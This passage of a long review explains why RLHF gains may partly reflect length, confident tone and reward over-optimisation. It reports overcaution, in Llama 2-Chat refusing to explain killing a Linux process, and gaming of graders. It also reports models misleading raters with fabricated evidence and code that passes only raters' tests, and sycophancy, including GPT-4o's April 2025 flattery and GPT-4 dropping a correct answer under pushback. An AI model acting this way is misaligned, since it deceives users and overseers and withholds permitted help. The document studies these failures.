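The WebGPT figure is less certain than it looks because PPO made those answers so much longer that few groups contained answers from both models. Tripling the KL penalty made the lengths overlap more and raised the share to 15%, but reduced the total gain to 0.20. On Stack, answers were already close to the maximum length before PPO, so lengthening them could add less reward.

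These shares also describe the reward model's scores, not people's opinions, so the table would not show any gain in accuracy from PPO that the reward model did not detect.

### Training for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1, and an answer half that length scores 0.5. For a simpler comparison, the researchers drew eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest. The Stanford group's simulated annotators compared each method's answers with the supervised model's on 500 prompts per task.

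| Method | WebGPT win rate (average length) | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length target | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length target, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did about as well as a formula that counts tokens. After this result, a win rate over the supervised model was no longer enough to show that PPO had taught a model what people value.

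The length-training result does not show that length explains all of the gain. On WebGPT, the length-trained model won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight answers won only 48%, with an average of 141 tokens. The pattern was the same on RLCD. If the judges had simply preferred longer answers, choosing the longest of eight would have won more often.

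Singhal and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetition is an easy way to reach a length target, but the supervised model rarely repeats itself, so the penalty discourages it. The policy then has to add something the supervised model might have written, such as more description. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became longer still and won less often. Rewarding length can therefore improve an answer's content, which fits the view that the model could already write better answers.

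Another weakness is that the judges were language models, which may favour length, so the win rates of both kinds of PPO may be too high. On WebGPT, ordinary PPO wrote almost twice as much as the length-trained model, but its win rate was only two points higher.

### Why reward models favour long answers

The researchers tried several changes to PPO, including the stronger KL penalty, a direct penalty on length and a rule that discarded very long answers. Most made answers shorter than ordinary PPO did, but answers always remained longer than the supervised model's, and some changes stopped the reward from rising. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128. The judges still preferred the shorter answers in 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, so the extra hundred tokens had made almost no difference to their preferences.

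The preference data favored longer answers only slightly. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by removing pairs until, for any difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one, and then trained new reward models.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
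| Accuracy, ordinary data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, ordinary data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of reward with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely more accurate than chance, which suggests that the original had learned little besides length. Balancing also left fewer pairs to train on, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed.

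The most encouraging result was on Stack. PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's 203, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's much longer answers 57% of the time. The Stack comparisons therefore contained useful information besides length, which a reward model could learn once the data no longer favoured long answers.

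To find out how a slight preference for longer answers in the data became a strong bias in the reward models, the researchers tracked each model's confidence about every training pair. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs. Among the pairs where a model became confident, the longer answer had usually won when the model was right, and the shorter answer had usually won when it was wrong. The models may therefore have learned to rely on length from a small number of easy pairs, while learning little from the rest.

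### Confident wording hides errors

Tone is harder to measure than length, but it can do more harm if it hides mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them from language models, and another group to rate the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and statements that contradicted the material in the prompt lowered it much less.

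To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer under the wrong prompt. The crowdworkers correctly called these answers irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though changing the prompt does not make a true statement false. The researchers suspected that raters form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgments.

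In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. They carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, but acknowledged that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

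A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only if raters notice the errors. Raters will miss more errors when a model sounds sure of itself, which makes it harder to train the model to be honest.

Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness raised the quality ratings or the reverse. At equal quality ratings, Llama 2 13B Chat, which had been through extensive RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models they compared. They called this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The models also differed in base model and training data, so RLHF may not be the cause.

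### When detail and layout help

If users like clear headings and fuller explanations, a model that learns to provide them has improved for those users. Someone who asks how to replace a bicycle tyre will get more help from eight numbered steps than from one sentence. Singhal and colleagues accepted that length can reflect how informative an answer is. When Hosking and colleagues checked answers themselves, they found fewer factual errors in those with more complex language, so a surface feature can be a useful clue to quality.

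A feature that indicates quality before training can stop doing so afterwards. In ordinary writing, longer answers may be better because their authors had more to say. Once training rewards length itself, a model can lengthen an answer without adding anything useful. AlpacaEval, an automatic test that uses GPT-4 as judge, originally did not correct for length because people also preferred longer answers. Its creators changed this after developers' models began to exploit GPT-4's preference for length more than they could have with human judges.

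### Adjusting the scores for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as those of the baseline, by then GPT-4 Turbo. They fitted a statistical model to the judge's past decisions:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−(quality + length + difficulty)))

The quality term depends on which models are competing, the length term depends on the difference in length between their answers, and the difficulty term depends on the instruction. The length term flattens out, so an extra 100 tokens matter less when the difference is already large. Setting the length term to zero gives the corrected win rate. For example, if a model wins 60% of comparisons, the three terms add up to about 0.4. If the length term is 0.6, removing it leaves −0.2, which gives a corrected win rate of 45%.

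The researchers tested the correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed. The correction narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Corrected scores also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

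Companies' own models, which often gave shorter answers, mostly rose in the corrected ranking. Near the top, three open models with preference training each fell eight places because other models overtook them, though their win rates fell by only 2.4 to 4.9 points. The highest-placed of the three dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. The correction can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only its best ones whole. The correction raised the win rate of these answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard they added reduced the corrected figure to 12.2%.

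People's votes also need correcting for length and style. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), Chatbot Arena's operators added length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model behind their ranking. They measured each difference as a proportion, (A − B)/(A + B), so that 500 tokens against 520 counts as a small difference and 20 against 40 as a large one. With the four features on a common scale, length had a coefficient of 0.249, and the formatting features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. Between two otherwise equal models, the one whose response is one unit longer on this scale has a 56% chance of winning.

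Small differences can change a close ranking. When LMSYS adjusted its ranking for length and style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places. LMSYS warned that the adjustment may remove real quality along with style, since an answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step is longer and more likely to be right.

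### Removing length from the reward

Correcting a ranking does not change how a model behaves. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to correct the reward model instead:

1. They gave it two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and trained the sum of the two to predict people's choices.
2. They trained the length output to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality output not to.
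3. They discarded the length output and used only the quality output during reinforcement learning.

The correlation between reward and length fell almost to zero, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Both reward models look worse when the test pairs are split by length.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
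| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Quality output only | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary reward model agreed with them less than half the time. The new model did better, but its accuracy on these cases was still below 50%. Its near-zero correlation with length therefore did not prove that the length bias was gone.

The correction produced better answers. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with each reward model, adding a length penalty when they used the ordinary one, and compared answers of about the same average length. Both GPT-4 and a panel of eight students preferred the answers from models trained with the corrected reward model. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

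### How much of the gain remains

The share of RLHF's improvement that remains after these corrections varies between studies. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback-trained and imitation-trained models at the larger sizes, and Google's feedback-trained summaries kept most of their lead after an adjustment for length. Singhal and colleagues' results on WebGPT are much less favorable to RLHF, but their Stack experiment produced answers that were both shorter and better liked. The claim that most of the gain came from length is well supported for some public datasets and small models of 2023, but it is wrong as a general account of RLHF.

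The gain can be large even when answers stay about the same length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, doubled its average answer length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version that adjusts the reward for length raised the model's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Length can't explain that improvement, but style might, because a language model judges the benchmark. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of such judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

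People still like long answers. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

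Tone also affects votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena votes in April 2025 and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Length still had by far the largest effect of any style feature, with a coefficient of 0.238, almost the same as the year before. The site's text ranking adjusted for style by default by October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. But the right adjustment depends on the task. Style had different effects on answers based on web search, so the operators left that ranking unadjusted while they studied the matter, according to the August 2025 entry in LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025).

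Recent reward models have the same bias. The best of the corrected models in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) still had a correlation of 0.468 with length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 for reward models that developers had trained to avoid length bias. A further correction left most of these about the same and raised one from 0.37 to 0.44. Some correlation would be reasonable if the longer answers were better, so these figures alone don't show how much of it is error.

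Even a correction that succeeds in shortening answers can make a model worse in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a penalty for each token. The penalty shortened answers, but it also made the model state more confidence in them and get more trivia questions wrong, although its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the change came from the correction and not from RLHF itself. Their explanation is that length and confidence both raise the reward, and when length no longer does, training increases confidence more.

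Tests on a fixed set of answers can't detect this, because the trained model writes answers unlike those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues proved that such tests can give identical results whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it to another feature or made the answers worse, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out the last two outcomes. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two starting models, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers.

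## When a higher reward stops meaning a better answer

Training can exaggerate features other than length, which is only the easiest to measure. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and every explanation of RLHF's success assumes that the answers the model scores higher are usually better. This assumption is safest for answers like the ones people compared, but the policy writes fewer of those as training continues.

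Over-optimisation in RLHF means raising the reward model's score past the point where answers stop getting better. It is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. In the course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy gets higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what users want.

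### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would take a huge number of judgments, because somebody would have to rate the policy's answers at every stage of training. The study that most later work builds on avoided the expense. In October 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for people:

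1. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold model.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. These were the proxies.
4. The researchers optimised a policy against a proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with both models.

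The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. For example, the policy had to answer the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

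Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the one it started from. Then

best-of-N sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-N sampling, d can be calculated from the number of answers, N, because the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

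The best-of-N curve below uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration. A gold score of zero is the starting policy's average, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold model's scores.

| Answers drawn (N) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
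| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), which here is 2. Once the pool exceeds about 147 answers, enlarging it makes the proxy's top-scoring answer worse on average. At about 24 million answers, the gold score would be back to zero. Even at the peak, the gold score is only half what it would be if the initial slope had continued (1 instead of 2), and this ratio holds for any α and β.

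Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, so it does more than fit known points. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It can't hold at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted the rest of the curve better than the alternatives they tried.

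PPO moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N sampling did for the same gain, and its gold score also started to fall further out. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score, and PPO reached a somewhat higher gold score before it fell.

### What moves the peak

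Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks and gentler declines. More comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved results a lot, but training on the same ones four times did not help.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that answer quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. The larger policy started from better answers and gained less from optimisation.

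More surprisingly, the KL penalty didn't change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only kept the policy from moving as far, much as ending the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Limiting the distance is still useful to a developer who can't see the gold curve, and Lambert calls the penalty the main lever in practice.

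Random noise in the proxy's score makes gains look larger than they are. Suppose the score is the true quality of an answer plus noise, and that quality and noise vary equally. Then true quality rises by only half a point for each point gained on the proxy, because the other half is noise. For quality to fall, the relation between score and quality has to change as the answers change, as it can with length. The researchers connect noise with α and this change on unfamiliar answers mostly with β.

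The gold model, which stands in for human judgment in these experiments, can itself be wrong. Out of 30,000 answers to the riddle about what has holes but holds water, the proxy scored a pothole highest. The gold model gave that answer 0.55, more than it gave the correct answer, a sponge. The curves measure how far the proxy's scores diverge from the gold model's. They don't measure the gap between what raters choose and what is good for them, and Gao and colleagues name this omission as the study's main limitation.

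The preference comparisons may be the valuable part of RLHF, but a model can over-optimize on them even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments instead of a gold score. Win rates rose and then fell in the same way, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted them with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the win rate at each distance from the starting model but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

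In 2026 researchers were still working out how far they could safely optimize against a proxy reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that where answer quality peaks must depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and examines how large a KL budget a given number of comparisons can support.

### Asking several reward models

If a policy exploits the quirks of one reward model, a developer can train several and trust a score only when the models agree.

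| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Answer B | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Answer B has the higher average because of one very high score, which is probably a mistake. Answer A ranks higher if the developer uses the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the scores from the average.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested all three rules in a setup like Gao's. Using several reward models was almost always better than using one. With best-of-N sampling, taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented any visible over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Plain averaging failed with that many wrong labels. With PPO, the same two rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

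Two months later, researchers at Google reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023). They found that reward models trained on the same data can disagree about a policy's answers, so a policy may improve by one model's scores and not by another's. Ensembles helped, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs rather than differing only in fine-tuning. But policies still exploited some mistakes that every member made. In the example, if all three models overrate confident wording, even the lowest score will be too high for a confident wrong answer.

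*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the models' average reward. That average approaches the true reward if the models' errors are independent, but if they share a bias, the policy settles on the biased target no matter how many models are added. Reward models that learned from the same raters are likely to share those raters' biases.

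### Reward, accuracy and benchmarks can part ways

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, saw over-optimisation as one case of a wider problem, which they called objective mismatch. The term comes from robotics and control, where a system may learn to predict its surroundings and then use the predictions to choose actions. The most accurate predictor doesn't always lead to the best actions. RLHF has three parts that developers train or design separately, and each pair can come apart:

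- The reward model and the policy. Engineers tend to look for a stable run in which reward keeps rising, but a reward model that is easy to optimise may not be one that follows quality well.
- The reward model and the evaluations. Developers choose reward models by how accurately they predict held-out comparisons, usually 60% to 75%. Nobody had established how that figure relates to the quality of the final assistant.
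- The policy and the evaluations. A policy can gain reward while its scores on benchmarks stay level or fall.

The paper reports no new experiments, but others' results support its argument. The Stanford group's simulated raters ranked training methods almost as people did, but were much less useful as a source of reward. Lambert's lecture quotes the 2023 technical report on Qwen, a Chinese model family, which found that DPO raised human preference but lowered benchmark scores. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick had placed second on Chatbot Arena, but it had used a special version that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released placed far down the same ranking.

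Lambert and Calandra blamed objective mismatch for some of the most ridiculed behaviour of 2023, such as Llama 2-Chat's refusal to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. In a later lecture, Lambert attributed this more to developers' caution at the time than to the method, and noted that the complaint faded quickly. The two explanations can both be true, since Meta wanted a cautious model and its reward models' scores didn't show that caution had gone too far.

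DPO defines the reward in terms of the policy, which removes one of the three gaps. The comparisons may still fail to reflect what users need, and the evaluations may not detect that failure.

### Assistants that agree with the user

Sycophancy is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy. It matters more than length because it concerns what the answer says. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for four forms of sycophancy in five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat.

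| Form | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Ask for comments on a poem, argument or solution, and say whether you like it | Comments were warmer when the user liked or had written the text, and harsher when the user disliked it |
| Giving way | After a correct answer, reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Answers | Suggest a wrong answer while saying you are unsure | Accuracy fell by up to 27%, the most for Llama 2; GPT-4 held up best |
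| Mimicry | Ask about a famous poem but name the wrong poet | Assistants often repeated the error, though they could name the right poet when asked |

In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user doubted this, it apologised and changed its answer to India.

To find out whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted the rater's choice from these features alone. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top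 one. Raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

Optimising against the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling, with up to 32 answers, made mimicry and wrong answers that agreed with the user less common. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, mimicry and biased feedback increased. The effect of optimising against the same reward model on mimicry therefore depended on the starting model, the prompts and the method. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

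These results show that sycophancy does not come from RLHF alone, and that the reward model failed to remove it. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored, best-of-N sampling chose less sycophantic answers. The reward model could therefore detect sycophancy, but without the request its scores penalized it too little.

A last experiment used 266 common misconceptions and deliberately persuasive answers that endorsed them. The reward model scored these answers above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, because they couldn't tell which answer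 was true. Flattery can't explain their choices, since they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind came in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that ran ChatGPT. The new version praised almost anything. When a user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", it called this incredibly powerful. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

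OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had looked good separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert thinks this happened because reinforcement learning pushes hardest on whichever objective is easiest to improve.

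The warning signs before release were weak. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good.

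Casper, Davies and colleagues had described the underlying problem two years earlier in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Developers usually judge a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the result. Training and evaluation then both rely on human approval, so when one fails, the other tends to fail too. OpenAI had relied partly on users' approval both to train the update and to clear it for release.

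The case is weaker evidence about RLHF in 2023, when paid raters with written instructions made the comparisons. Users rate answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, so they have more reason than paid raters to reward agreement.

### How a slight bias grows

Sharma's team found only a modest preference for agreement, which seems too small to produce a model like the withdrawn GPT-4o. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence was observational and did not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm. It tries to trace how the comparisons lead to a biased reward and how that reward then affects the policy.

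The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how much the last step can amplify a slight preference among raters. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward difference of 0.2. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that flattered users 10% of the time would then do so 45% of the time, or 86% with β at 0.05.

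Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026) took this into account when examining three collections of comparisons, including Chatbot Arena votes and the Anthropic data. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The study concludes that preference data encourages agreement in particular situations rather than flattery in general, depending on the subject, the user's openness to correction and the instructions to raters.

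That is better news for developers than the 2023 findings, because developers can look for cases where raters reward agreement with a false claim. But a small average bias doesn't guarantee a small effect after training.

### Can training teach a model to fool its raters?

A policy might learn to make the errors that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a coding model of similar size wrote short programs. The researchers trained both with PPO. For the questions, they used either a reward model for that task or a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The coding model was rewarded for passing each problem's two easiest tests, because people in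 a trial run had checked programs with only a few simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew which model had written the answer or program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
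|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Raters' approval rose after training, but correctness hardly changed. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the higher approval. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and many passed every test a rater wrote. One of them passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the rater's tests, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

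For a while this was the standard evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then examined the code and found that the setup was far from ordinary. During training, the program cut each story to a few hundred tokens, so in about 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When they repeated the training, the model learned to answer about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B.

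They then reran the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full text and using the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. Access to the full story was therefore the main reason for the improvement, but the newer model or its prompting also made a difference.

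Wen's team answered that limited information was part of the design, because people who check long documents in a hurry don't see everything either. The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues had enough compute to rerun only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. Chandna's team accepts that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

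The human measurements still show that a policy trained against a judge that can't check the facts learns to sound right, and that people then find its errors harder to catch. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on correctness improved and misled raters far less often. The honesty argument likewise depends on the judge being able to check the facts, and neither study measured how often commercial RLHF fails to meet that condition.

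### Which problems better practice can fix

In July 2023, Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which developers could address with better methods while still using RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would take a different approach to overcome.

Careless rating is one of the tractable problems. Companies often pay raters per example, which gives them a reason to hurry, but a company can pay or check them differently. A rater's restricted view is also tractable. In one experiment, people judged a robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, so it looked to the raters as if it was grasping the object. A second camera angle would have shown that it wasn't.

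One fundamental problem is that people struggle to judge work on difficult tasks. In one study, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, and raters will probably miss more as models come to know more than they do. Another problem follows from Schulman's point that comparisons give little idea of how much better one answer is. Suppose raters always value one type of answer at 1. They value another type at 10 in 40% of cases, but at 0 in the other 60% because they overlook its merits. The second type is worth 4 on average, but the first wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model will favour the first.

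The researchers admitted that the boundary is not sharp. Sycophancy appears on both sides of it, once because raters are biased and once because people can be misled. The researchers wanted developers to add other safeguards that fail in different ways, but they did not advise against using RLHF.

Lambert sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where models exploit graders and test programs instead of solving the task.

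### Fresh comparisons as a remedy

The usual reply is that sensible developers don't optimise against one fixed reward model for long. They can keep the scores reliable by collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, as Meta did every week for Llama 2.

Gao and colleagues estimated that covering the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the gold score. For a reinforcement learning curve with α at 1 and β at 0.5, a single round peaks at a d of about 2.7, with a gold score of 1.36. Covering the same distance in five rounds would add 2.19, for a total of 3.55, and the peak would move five times further out. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. The extra rounds also wouldn't reduce the losses from random noise.

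Meta's experience with Llama 2 fits the prediction. The researchers also scored each version with a more general reward model trained on public data, to check whether their own reward scores were drifting away from human preferences. They reported no divergence so far and suspected that the repeated updates had helped prevent it. But both reward models were trained on human comparisons, so the check could not reveal errors that human raters generally make.

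The timing of new labels also matters. According to Casper and colleagues, a developer who collects them too often wastes information in the old ones, while one who waits too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. Repeated rounds can also entrench the reward model's mistakes. Features it overrates become more common in the answers people compare, while features it underrates disappear, so raters can no longer choose them.

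New human comparisons correct a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar answers, if people judge those answers well. They don't help when the raters themselves prefer worse answers. For example, an update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI thought this feedback had probably made the model more sycophantic.

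## How feedback training changes generalisation and variety

New comparisons cover only the prompts a developer thought to include. Users will send others, so an assistant has to generalise, which means doing well on prompts unlike those in its training data. Some users also need varied answers, as when a novelist asks for ten different plots. RLHF appears to improve generalisation but reduce variety, and a good explanation of its success should account for both effects.

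In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, first released in October 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) measured how each stage of training affects generalisation and variety.

### Prompts unlike the training data

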